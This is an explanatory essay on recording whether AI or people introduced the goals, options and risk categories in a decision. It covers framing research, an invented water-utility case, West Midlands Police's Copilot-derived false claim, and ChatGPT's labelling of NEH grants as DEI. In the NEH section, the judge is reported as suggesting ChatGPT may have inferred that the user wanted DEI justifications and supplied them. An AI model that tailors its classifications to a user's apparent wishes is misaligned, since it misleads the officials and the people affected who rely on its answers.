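# Recording whether AI or people supplied the goals, options and risk categories in a decision

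## What is a problem framing, and what does its origin mean?

A problem framing is the set of goals, options and risk categories in place before anyone makes a decision. People have always supplied these, alone or in committee, but many now prepare decisions with AI systems that write text. Such a system can add a goal or an option in a sentence that looks like any other in the document. Few researchers have studied how organisations keep track of which parts came from AI, so much of the evidence comes from related subjects such as the psychology of choice, writing, software and public inquiries.

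In an invented example, a water utility owns a 1970s pumping station whose pumps fail more often every winter. The board must decide what to do, and an asset manager has two weeks to write the briefing. She describes the situation to an AI assistant, pastes in some maintenance reports and asks for a draft, which she, an engineer and the assistant then revise many times. The version that reaches the board has one goal, to keep supply interruptions under six hours a year at the lowest cost over thirty years. It offers three options: refurbish the pumps, build a new station on the same site, or lay a pipe from a neighbouring station and close the old one. It groups the risks into supply interruption, cost overrun and water quality during the works.

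A goal is an outcome the utility wants to bring about, and an option is a course of action the board could choose. A risk category is a heading under which the utility collects and compares things that might go wrong. Each goal, option or risk category is a framing element. The briefing has no heading for flooding, so nobody scores the site for it. It also doesn't list the option of mending the leaks downstream, which would leave the station with less water to pump. A board member who reads the briefing cannot tell who drew up the lists, or whether anyone considered these two elements and dropped them.

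### Why the set-up matters

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used a classroom questionnaire to ask students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease likely to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Only 22% chose the programme under which 400 people would die for certain, and the rest chose the one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two versions are equivalent, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and the gamble saves 200 people on average in both.

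*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found the effect again, at a smaller size, among 88,181 people in 47 countries. In the survey's raw data, reported in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66% chose the certain programme when the options described lives saved, and 37% chose it when they described deaths. The gap was about 30 points, compared with 50 in the original study. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. One suggestion is that the two wordings carry different information, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found the effect even when the descriptions left nothing out, so missing information cannot be the whole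 explanation.

None of this predicts what a board will do when it has engineers present and weeks to think. Rachev and colleagues found no link between how much the wording influenced people and how closely they said they followed pandemic safety rules.

A less famous problem in the 1981 article more closely resembles the utility's list of options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) combined the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% picked the opposite pair. The opposite pair is better because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular pair gives the same chances of winning $240 and losing $760. When the experimenters added up the amounts and presented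 each pair as a single option, all 86 people asked chose the better one. A utility that puts the pumping station on one agenda and the leaking pipes on another may be making the same mistake.

Respondents in these experiments receive a finished problem, which professionals seldom do. *The Reflective Practitioner* (Schön, 1984) uses the term "problem setting" for deciding what the decision is, what ends it serves and what means are available. In Schön's example, planners choosing what road to build have to sort out mixed questions of geography, money and politics. Once they have settled on a road, engineers have techniques for working out how best to build it. If the finished road then destroys a neighbourhood, the planners have to sort out such questions again. Schön held that no technique can set the problem, because that involves choosing to "name the things to which we will attend". The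 three risk headings in the briefing are examples of such names.

Data scientists' version of problem framing is called problem formulation, which means turning a broad aim into something a model can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one case. One of them worked for six months in the data science team of a large American company, whose subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The business side decided that a good lead was a person whom a given dealer would finance. Too few dealers shared their lending decisions, however, so the teams turned to credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. Business analysts then offered the market wisdom that a score above 500 greatly improved a borrower's chances,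 and the definition of a good lead became a person with a score above 500.

Almost every applicant had some chance of reaching a dealer under the earlier formulation, but applicants below 500 might not reach any under the later one. The company halted the project when the model could not separate people above the threshold from those below it well enough.

People did all the framing in that company, and software only limited what they could ask. Even so, the 500 had several sources. The manager supplied the aim, the analysts supplied the number, and the shortage of dealer data made a number necessary. Passi and Barocas could trace these sources because they had more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes, which is more than most organisations will ever have about one of their own decisions.

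### Four questions in one

Someone who asks where a framing element came from may want to know who first introduced it, who worded it, who adopted it, or what prompted it.

An element's origin is the person or AI system that first introduced it into the work on a decision. The term deliberately applies only to that decision. If the engineer remembers an option from a former employer and suggests it for the pumping station, the engineer is its origin there, no matter who first thought of it.

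Wording provenance refers to who produced the words, and idea provenance to who produced the content, whoever worded it. The two can easily differ. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis the AI proposed, and another who dictates every goal and uses the AI as a typist. Counting who typed what would misattribute the ideas in both cases, and working out from the finished text where the ideas came from is much harder.

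A person with authority adopts an element by accepting it, whoever introduced it. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes software that would keep a lasting map of a worker's goals and mark which ones the worker stated and which the system proposed. It also warns against giving a goal that the system inferred from behaviour the same standing as one the worker has endorsed. Committees often adopt many elements at once. For example, a board that approves a briefing with three risk headings adopts all three, though it may never have discussed them.

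What prompted an element is the hardest of the four to determine. Kim and colleagues tried to do so with CoTrace, a system that breaks the goals in a conversation into small requirements and has a language model judge who created each one and which earlier remarks influenced it. Across 638 logs of people working with chatbots, the models' share of the goal-shaping was only 11–26%, depending on the task. But users often created requirements in response to the assistant's work. The researchers sorted 30 user requirements by hand and found that in 60% of cases the assistant had first delivered a draft, a plan or other material, and the user had then seen what else was needed. Users also influence the assistant's requirements, as when a user states a vague aim and the assistant fills in the details. CoTrace's figures are estimates because a model makes the judgements, although the researchers'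 manual checks put its accuracy above 90%.

All four answers can differ for a single heading in the utility's briefing. The assistant introduced contamination as a risk, the engineer worded it as "water quality during the works", the operations director adopted it, and a customer's complaint among the maintenance reports prompted it.

### Provenance, records and agents

Provenance is the general word for this kind of history. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, describes it as a record of the people, organisations, things and activities involved in making or influencing something. That can be a file, a car or an idea, so a risk category can have provenance just as a document can.

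The lineage of a passage or framing element is the chain of recorded links back through its earlier versions. Co-editing, meaning successive changes to the same text by people and AI systems, makes those links harder to establish. The W3C standard counts one thing as derived from another only if the earlier thing affected the later one in some way. In its example, a painter mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. If the engineer reads the assistant's list of risks, closes the window and writes her own, the standard leaves whoever fills in the record to judge whether her list derives from the assistant's.

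The word "agent" has two meanings here. W3C defines an agent as anything that bears some form of responsibility for an activity or a thing, which can include running software. In AI, an agent is a system that works through a task in several steps and chooses its own actions, often by calling other programs such as a search engine or a database. An agent trace is the machine-made log of such a system's messages, tool calls (requests to other programs) and outputs.

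A decision record, by contrast, is the set of documents an organisation keeps about a decision, such as the briefing, minutes and correspondence. A decision record with a separate entry for each element is a decision log. The pumping station's log would have one entry for each goal, option and risk heading. The trace might show when contamination first came up, and the minutes might show when the director accepted it. Neither would include a remark made in the corridor, so for that the utility depends on source memory, which is a person's memory of where an idea or text came from.

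In *Transparent Provenance Derivation for User Decisions*, Nunes, Chen and colleagues proposed simulating the reasoning behind a decision afterwards, because they thought it unrealistic to expect people to note their reasons every time. In their example, a researcher picks hospitals for a drug trial, weighing patient numbers, cost and approval time. A program applies the researcher's known preferences together with some habits that psychologists have observed, such as a dislike of extreme options. If the program reaches the researcher's actual choice, the system keeps the simulated reasoning as a plausible explanation. This is thin evidence, since different reasons can lead to the same hospital. The method is also of little use for finding the origin of a framing, because the simulation starts from a given list of options and does not show how an option got onto the list.

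### What an organisation might want the answer for

The most obvious use of recording a framing's origin is to find causes. If the new station floods, an investigator will want to know whether the assistant never listed flooding or somebody removed it from the list. An omission by the assistant would point to the tool and the instructions people gave it, while a removal would point to how the utility reviews drafts.

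Knowing the origin can also help a team look for what is missing before it decides. Molinaro and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important, including in strategic decisions for organisations. An assistant may well fill some of those gaps. But if all three options for the pumping station came from the assistant's first reply, the asset manager has good reason to ask someone else for a fourth.

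Disclosure is a third use, but the usual question, "did you use AI?", is poorly suited to it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, objects that the question does not distinguish a reviewer who polishes her own assessment with AI from one who submits AI-written objections she cannot defend. Ye also points to interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists kept quiet about AI help because colleagues might take it for laziness. A utility whose staff feel the same way will get an incomplete record even with a good form.

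Knowing whether AI or a person introduced an element is not enough to assign responsibility for it, though that is the first use people tend to think of. On Ye's account, a reviewer who has checked a model's criticism, agrees with it and can defend it has made it her own, and no trace can establish whether she has done so. This argument comes from a workshop paper and has no data behind it, but a small test by Kim and colleagues points the same way. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, examined the same logs of students' work with an AI and found broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student a mark of 0 and the other left the mark at 100.

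They disagreed about what the student owed, which no one could determine from the logs. The utility would also have to decide what its own staff owe, preferably before anything goes wrong. Its operations director may have to answer for the missing flood heading because accepting the headings was her job, even though she introduced none of them.

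## How did a chatbot's false claim enter a police decision unrecorded?

The pumping station example is invented, but an English police force had a similar problem in 2025. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, recommended keeping supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The force's report explaining its reasons mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable twice told MPs that AI had nothing to do with the mistake. He then wrote to them that the false claim had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

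The false match was evidence rather than a framing element, but it was part of the case for a risk category, disorder by visiting fans. Investigators needed to know who introduced the false match, when, and who accepted it. The utility would want to know the same things about a risk heading.

### From the Dutch call to the written report

For a large event, British police usually appoint a gold commander to set the strategy, a silver commander to turn it into a plan and several bronze commanders to run parts of it. The force first planned for Maccabi fans to attend. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, says the force had different ways to manage them, such as keeping them in a "bubble" apart from home fans and residents. By early September the force also had intelligence of a call among some local people to "arm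 themselves" before the match.

On 1 October a chief inspector who headed the force's football unit held a video call with Dutch police commanders. They had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when serious disorder broke out. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that the force changed its position after this call and after reading several official Dutch reports. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, whose office inspects police forces in England and Wales, was writing to the home secretary. A review by football policing specialists called the force's assessment of Amsterdam the "tipping point", and the chief constable later agreed.

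Nobody recorded the call or took minutes, but the chief inspector made handwritten notes. According to his account in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told the silver commander about the call that night and the gold commander the next day. He also said that he typed up the notes as an email, threw away the handwritten version, and sent the email up the chain of command on 9 October, eight days after the call.

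By the time he sent the email, the force had already told Birmingham's safety advisory group that it preferred to have no away fans. The city council convenes the group, which includes police and others and advises on safety at events. The silver commander briefed the group orally at its meeting on 7 October. Two days later its chair asked the force for a "slightly more clear rationale", because the proposal had been challenged. The gold commander answered in a letter on 10 October. On 16 October the force briefed the group again, and the chair then advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi supporters no tickets.

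The prime minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The chair asked the force for a written report of its information for another meeting on 24 October, where the group would consider the matter afresh. The silver commander wrote the report, which contained far more material than the oral briefings, and the ban stayed in place. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report.

| Claim in the 24 October report | What Cooke found | Public explanation of its source |
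|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place | Microsoft Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200 | A "professional assumption", according to the chief constable |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact | None beyond that |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas | None |
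| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag, and official reports contain three incidents involving flags | None |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver | None |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | None |
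| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | None |

The history of the 5,000-officer figure can be traced, and AI may have played no part in it. According to the force's records of the October call, the Dutch had deployed about 2,000 officers. The gold commander used that number on 10 October, but a fortnight later the figure was 5,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers during the call, but were referring to an Israeli national team match in Paris. Someone in the force may have applied the Paris number to Amsterdam, and if so, nobody recorded the change.

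### Three explanations for one match

When MPs first asked about West Ham on 1 December, the chief constable blamed the error on "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI. According to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), he blamed "one individual doing one Google search". Six days later he wrote to correct himself, naming Copilot and offering a "profound apology".

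He may well have believed each answer when he gave it. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. Others in the force knew by then. The MPs also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that whoever used it did not at first tell the most senior officers. They still criticised him for not checking, after they had asked him specifically about AI five weeks before that hearing. He retired soon after the home secretary said she had no confidence in him.

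An interviewee told inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a fluent invention by the model. The chief constable had told the inspectors, too, that the force used no AI tools in preparing the report, so without that interviewee they might have had only the denial. Neither Cooke's letter nor the MPs' report reproduces the query or Copilot's reply. The public evidence for the source of the match is therefore one person's statement and a letter from a chief constable who had twice been wrong about it. Both attribute the match to Copilot, and no one now disputes that.

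An ethics panel questioned the force about Copilot on 17 September, two weeks before the Dutch call. According to minutes reported by the JC, a Jewish newspaper, an assistant chief constable told the panel that the force already had a policy on access and permissible uses, and was still working out what training to offer. Office-based support staff would get the tool and frontline officers would not. A commander reading a finished report still can't tell from such rules which sentences came from Copilot.

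The report also did not go through the people most likely to question it. Police forces distinguish information, which can come from anywhere, from intelligence, which specialists have assessed. Cooke found that some material in the 24 October report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The errors then spread beyond the report. One officer told inspectors that the force drew its main media messages from it.

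### What the inspectors could reconstruct

The home secretary ordered the inspection on 31 October 2025 and asked on 27 November for a quick answer about this match. By mid-January Cooke's team had about 200 documents from the force, the city council, two national policing bodies and police in the Netherlands. The team had interviewed 20 people, including the chief constable, several commanders and the Dutch officers. It had also reviewed recordings and papers from four meetings of the force's gold group and from the advisory group's meetings of 7 and 16 October. Few organisations would do this much work to find out how one of their reports came to be wrong.

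The recordings settled a dispute over the minutes of 7 October, in which the police state their preference for a ban "in the absence of intelligence". At the January hearing, MPs took this to mean that nobody had mentioned the Dutch call, although it was supposedly the tipping point. The chief inspector told them that the group had heard the Dutch information at the October meeting, and that police do not count everything they learn as intelligence. One MP later called the force's account "not credible". Cooke heard the recording and found that the briefing covered the Dutch material and more. He judged it materially accurate, apart from a discrepancy that another officer introduced about how many Palestinian flags fans had burned. The minutes, though written in good faith, had therefore misled readers about what supported the ban, and only the recording could correct them.

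No recording of the Dutch call exists, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch said or how the chief inspector understood it. Interviewees gave conflicting accounts, and so did the documents, with the specialists' review even dating the call to 2 October. Both sides accept that a Dutch commander said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The force treated this as a judgement on the club's fans. Amsterdam police told the Home Affairs Committee in January 2026 that they had meant the disorder as a whole, including what local people did.

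By that time each side had a reputation to protect. The chief constable had suggested to MPs that Dutch politicians were pressing their police to change their story. But the Amsterdam mayor's report of November 2024 and a Dutch inspectorate's report of May 2025 both broadly match what the Dutch police said later. Neither report, however, can show what an officer in Birmingham heard on 1 October. His handwritten note might have shown this, because he made it before anyone had a reason to defend the decision. Without it, the inspectors depended on his email and on source memory.

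The lost note was one of several gaps in the force's records. Cooke saw no evidence that officers had made notes at the time for a number of key documents, and found that they wrote records long afterwards. The surviving information was scattered. The force's community impact assessment contained a different and more accurate account of Amsterdam from a Jewish security charity. When an MP asked why the commanders' version was missing from it, the assistant chief constable answered that the assessment is for contact with the community and does not cover what the police learn from partners. That division may be sensible, but it left two accounts of the same night in separate files, and no one had to reconcile them.

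### How much did Copilot contribute?

The dates support the view that the chatbot's false claim played only a small role in the decision. By 7 October, the force had told the advisory group that it wanted no away fans, in a briefing that Cooke thought largely accurate. The group gave its advice on 16 October. The West Ham match appeared in writing eight days later, as one of eight errors, and the sentence that Cooke quotes mentions no disorder at the match. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In his view, it affected both what the force told the group and how strongly it put its case. The MPs agreed.

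However, Cooke also wrote that although the oral briefing of 16 October left out the errors in the two written documents, the gold and silver commanders would "of course" have had those errors in mind when choosing what to recommend. He inferred this and cites no document for it. The inference is reasonable for the letter of 10 October, which the gold commander had already signed. For the West Ham match, it holds only if somebody had run the Copilot search by the time the commanders chose, and neither Cooke nor the MPs give a date for the search.

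The Home Affairs Committee went further than Cooke on AI. Citing confidential evidence, it reported that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that the 10 October letter already contained AI-derived material. If so, this matters more than the West Ham match, because Copilot's output reached the advisory group's chair six days before the group advised a ban, in reply to a request for better reasons. The committee does not identify which claims came from Copilot. One of the claims it lists from the letter, about 2,000 Dutch officers, matches the force's own record of the call, so Copilot may not have supplied everything the committee objects to.

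A third body dates the decision differently. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), investigates possible misconduct by police in England and Wales. In an update of 26 August, it said the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The briefing cannot have caused the group's advice, which was given eight days earlier. It could have supported the group's choice to keep that advice after reviewing it, which may be what the IOPC meant. An MP at the January hearing took 7 October as the date of the decision. How much AI had to do with the decision depends largely on which date is used. No published evidence connects Copilot with the briefing of 7 October. Copilot may have influenced the advice of 16 October through the gold commander's letter, and the group certainly had some of Copilot's output in front of it on 24 October.

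On this evidence, people in the force probably supplied the option of a ban, and Copilot supplied part of the argument for it. People also seem to have chosen which risks to stress. The MPs found that the police emphasized the danger from Maccabi's fans and played down the danger to them, despite the intelligence about people arming themselves, and no published document attributes that emphasis to AI. It is unclear whether the advisory group would have accepted a weaker argument. Its chair had asked for a clearer one, which suggests that the written reasons mattered, but the MPs thought the group challenged the police too little throughout.

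Confirmation bias and the use of Copilot can both help explain the error. An officer who already expects trouble from a club's fans is less likely to check a search result that seems to confirm it. The bias may also have shaped the query. The user may have asked Copilot a neutral question, such as when Maccabi last played in Britain, or may have asked for examples of Maccabi fans attacking people. Nobody outside the investigations can tell which without seeing the query.

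### Entries that would have settled the disputes

A decision log could have settled several of these questions with a line or two each. If whoever added the West Ham match had noted "Copilot search", the date and the query beside it, the chief constable would have had the right answer for MPs on 1 December. The date would also have shown whether the commanders could have known about the search result by 16 October. Similar notes beside the Amsterdam claims would have shown which of them the MPs' finding covers.

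The force needed only to keep the handwritten page from the Dutch call to have a record of what the chief inspector took down. He could have misheard, but sending the Dutch a typed copy the next day would have let them correct any mistakes, and would probably have caught the confusion over officer numbers before it reached the advisory group.

The force should also have recorded the ban on away fans as an option, along with who first proposed it. The force changed its mind at some point between the call and the meeting six days later, and the published accounts don't identify who made the proposal. The advisory group could have recorded when it adopted the advice and which papers its members had in front of them. That record would have shown whether the 24 October report was a basis for the decision or arrived after it.

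The most useful entry would have had to come from someone using Copilot without authorisation, who would therefore have had a reason to leave the line blank. Automatic software logs at least partly avoid this problem. No entry could have shown how much weight a commander gave to a claim after reading it.

The conduct investigation may still answer some of these questions. By August the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including emails and messages, and had told five people they were under investigation. It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It also alleges that the senior officer who led the work on the 24 October report failed to ensure its accuracy, and that the former chief constable may not have scrutinised it enough. The IOPC had reached no findings by then and stressed that disciplinary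 proceedings might not follow. Cooke had warned that his letter gave preliminary views and that he was not investigating individual conduct.

The inspectorate has since published its final report. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), a trade press article, describes the report as again setting out the force's contradictory evidence about Copilot. The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The inspectors want the national guidance on police intelligence to cover AI and chief constables to put quality checks on any risk assessment that AI helped to produce. On advisory groups, the government's April reply to the Home Affairs Committee committed only to exploring stronger guidance, pending more inspections.

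The inspectors also recommended that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI tools, and that people always verify what the tools produce. How much the declarations help will depend on how precise they are. A note at the top of the 24 October report that its author had used Copilot would have alerted the group to a problem. But members would still have had to check every claim in the document to find the West Ham match, unless the note was attached to the sentence about it.

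## Who made the category when officials named it and ChatGPT applied it?

In early April 2025 officials cancelled over 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and teaching. They cancelled most of them as "related to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and in many cases ChatGPT had made that classification. The prompt survives, along with a spreadsheet of more than a thousand answers to it, whereas nobody has published the Copilot query behind the West Ham error of the same year.

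On 7 May 2026 McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She held that they violated the Constitution's protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that the officials behind them had no authority over the agency's grants. She also traced how a category went from a president's order to a language model and then into a decision.

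### From an executive order to a cancellation list

The president supplied the term "DEI". On 20 January 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. McMahon notes that another order signed that day defined "gender ideology", but she cites no definition of DEI from the first order.

NEH staff then went through the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each grant's connection to the subjects in the orders as high, medium, low or not applicable, but did not cancel any grants as part of this review.

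On 12 March NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created to cut spending. Neither man had worked in government or administered grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words on a list he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that he ran no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual".

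NEH sent the two men its staff's ratings the next day. Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated not applicable, by his own account to find more to terminate. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. In its published list of the evidence, the American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of scholarly organisations and one of the plaintiffs, counts 1,162 descriptions (ACLS, 2026). It also includes a final sentence of the prompt, omitted from the ruling, in which Fox told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

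Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". He then combined these results with the staff's ratings. According to ACLS, he simply marked every grant that staff had flagged as DEI.

About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, including grants for editions of the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that officials labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason. That leaves roughly 400 without the label, which she found officials cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them.

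### Naming, defining, applying and adopting

The category "related to DEI" came from the president, but that doesn't explain why officials cancelled a grant to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany. The president's order supplied a name, and somebody still had to settle what the name covered, decide whether each grant came under it, and accept the results as a reason to act.

| Step | What it involves | Who did it at NEH |
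|---|---|---|
| Naming | Supplying the label | The president |
| Defining | Settling what the label covers | Nobody in the prompt, so ChatGPT had to supply a working meaning |
| Applying | Deciding whether a particular grant fits | NEH staff, Fox with his word list, and ChatGPT |
| Adopting | Accepting the results as grounds for action | Fox and Cavanaugh, under the acting chair's name |

The same four steps apply to risk categories. If the water utility's assistant lists "water quality during the works" and an engineer later decides that brown but harmless tap water belongs in that category, the assistant named the risk and the engineer partly defined it.

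One of the cancelled grants would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a mob killed Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. ChatGPT answered that the grant related to DEI because the film explores an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed when lawyers questioned him, saying that the film concentrates on a single race. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chair, testified that the grant had nothing to do with DEI. NEH staff had presumably thought so too, since Fox was using ChatGPT on grants they had rated not applicable. All of these judgments used the president's term, but they differed on what it covered.

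Fox's wording partly determined what counted as DEI. The phrase "relate at all" set a very low bar, and asking whether DEI was a project's main purpose would probably have produced fewer yeses. ChatGPT had to supply the rest of the meaning. It answered yes to the house in Albany because the project celebrated the "culture of Dutch colonial period", and yes to an edition of Roman laws because it would help people understand Roman history and law. It also answered yes to discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no to a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

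From enough of these answers, a reader can work out roughly what meaning ChatGPT applied. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which the explanation rested only on a project's connection with a particular race, gender or other protected trait. In others, a word such as "culture" or "inclusive" seems to have been enough. But the explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompt asked for the yes or no first. A language model writes its reply in order, so each explanation came after the answer and may be a justification for it rather than its cause.

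Fox may well have had a similar meaning in mind from the start. When lawyers asked how he decided what counted as a minority, he said "any ethnicity, culture, gender", which is broad enough to include the Dutch settlers. But he said this in January 2026, when he had a reason to defend the labels and could have picked up the meaning from ChatGPT's explanations, which he had read long before. The word list is better evidence of his own views because he was using it before the 12 March meeting. It shows that his search already included race and sexuality, though it does little to explain the Roman laws.

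McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. Fox would then have influenced the meaning of DEI without stating it. Nobody tested this idea in the case. ChatGPT answered no to some descriptions, so it did not agree every time.

The law that governs NEH contained a definition of sorts. In it, Congress told the agency to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including that of minority, rural and tribal communities. McMahon found no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the law, which would have shown them that several of their search terms described work Congress wanted the agency to fund.

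It is also unclear who adopted the labels. On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its own "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside NEH. McDonald later testified that he "was the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and had not known that anyone used ChatGPT.

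Going by McMahon's findings, nobody with authority over the grants really adopted these labels. Fox and Cavanaugh accepted them but had no legal power over the grants. McDonald, who had that power, objected to some of the labels and then let DOGE use his name.

### "The devil made me do it"

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. It said Fox had only used the tool to bring out context in the grant descriptions. McMahon rejected this argument and compared it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, which was whether a grant related at all to DEI. It had then used the answers to justify the cancellations.

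Fox's best reply was that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". That would have mattered if he had checked them, but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had decided not to cancel after reading ChatGPT's explanation and disagreeing with it. McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI could offer the same excuse, and courts punish them anyway. She held that once the government adopts AI classifications in its official actions, they become its own for constitutional purposes.

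This settles who is legally responsible, but not who decided what DEI meant. Responsibility would have been the same if an intern had filled in the column. McMahon writes that DOGE "defined" the criterion, and also that Fox left DEI undefined. Both statements can be true, because Fox chose the question and ChatGPT had to interpret the term "DEI" in it. McMahon didn't need to decide who supplied the meaning. When the government argued that the court would have to examine each grant separately, she answered that it made no difference whether the label came from "DOGE, ChatGPT, or DOGE using ChatGPT", since officials marked the grant for cancellation in any case.

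To avoid a repeat, an agency would also need to know whether officials wanted a category as broad as the one ChatGPT applied. If ChatGPT stretched the category beyond what they intended, a written definition and a check on a sample of the answers might have prevented much of the damage, but these would not have helped if officials wanted it that broad.

The evidence points at least partly to the second explanation. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to get a grant cancelled. A no gave little protection, since the two officials refused McDonald's request to spare projects with no DEI component and cancelled about 400 grants that had no DEI label. McDonald recalled that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible. Many of the grants that ChatGPT labelled would probably have been cancelled whatever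 it answered.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds, but she did not order immediate payment. The case is now before the Second Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, that court is still considering whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection. McMahon's statement about adopted AI classifications comes from the equal protection part of her ruling, so the appeal could affect it. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal about NEH's closed offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

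### How the court found out

None of this was in the 27 documents that the government first gave the court as the complete basis for the decision. They contained no selection criteria and no trace of keyword searches or AI. In July 2025, before she knew about ChatGPT or the details of DOGE's role, McMahon ruled provisionally that the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but had not yet shown that they were likely to win on DOGE's lack of authority. With the full record, she decided both points in their favour.

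Getting that record took months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, says the government resisted producing more documents and allegedly refused to search DOGE's records. McMahon ordered it to do so in December 2025. In February, after the government missed a deadline, she answered another complaint with "Produce the documents now." The government eventually handed over about 3,700 more.

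The most useful of these was Fox's spreadsheet, which contained the prompt, the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT's explanations appear word for word in later lists, so the plaintiffs could show that Fox had copied them. The emails showed who overruled whom. Even a complete log of the exchange with ChatGPT would not have contained two facts that the lawyers had to question the men to learn. Fox said under oath that he had not known how ChatGPT interpreted DEI, and Cavanaugh said that the two of them had not looked beyond the grant descriptions.

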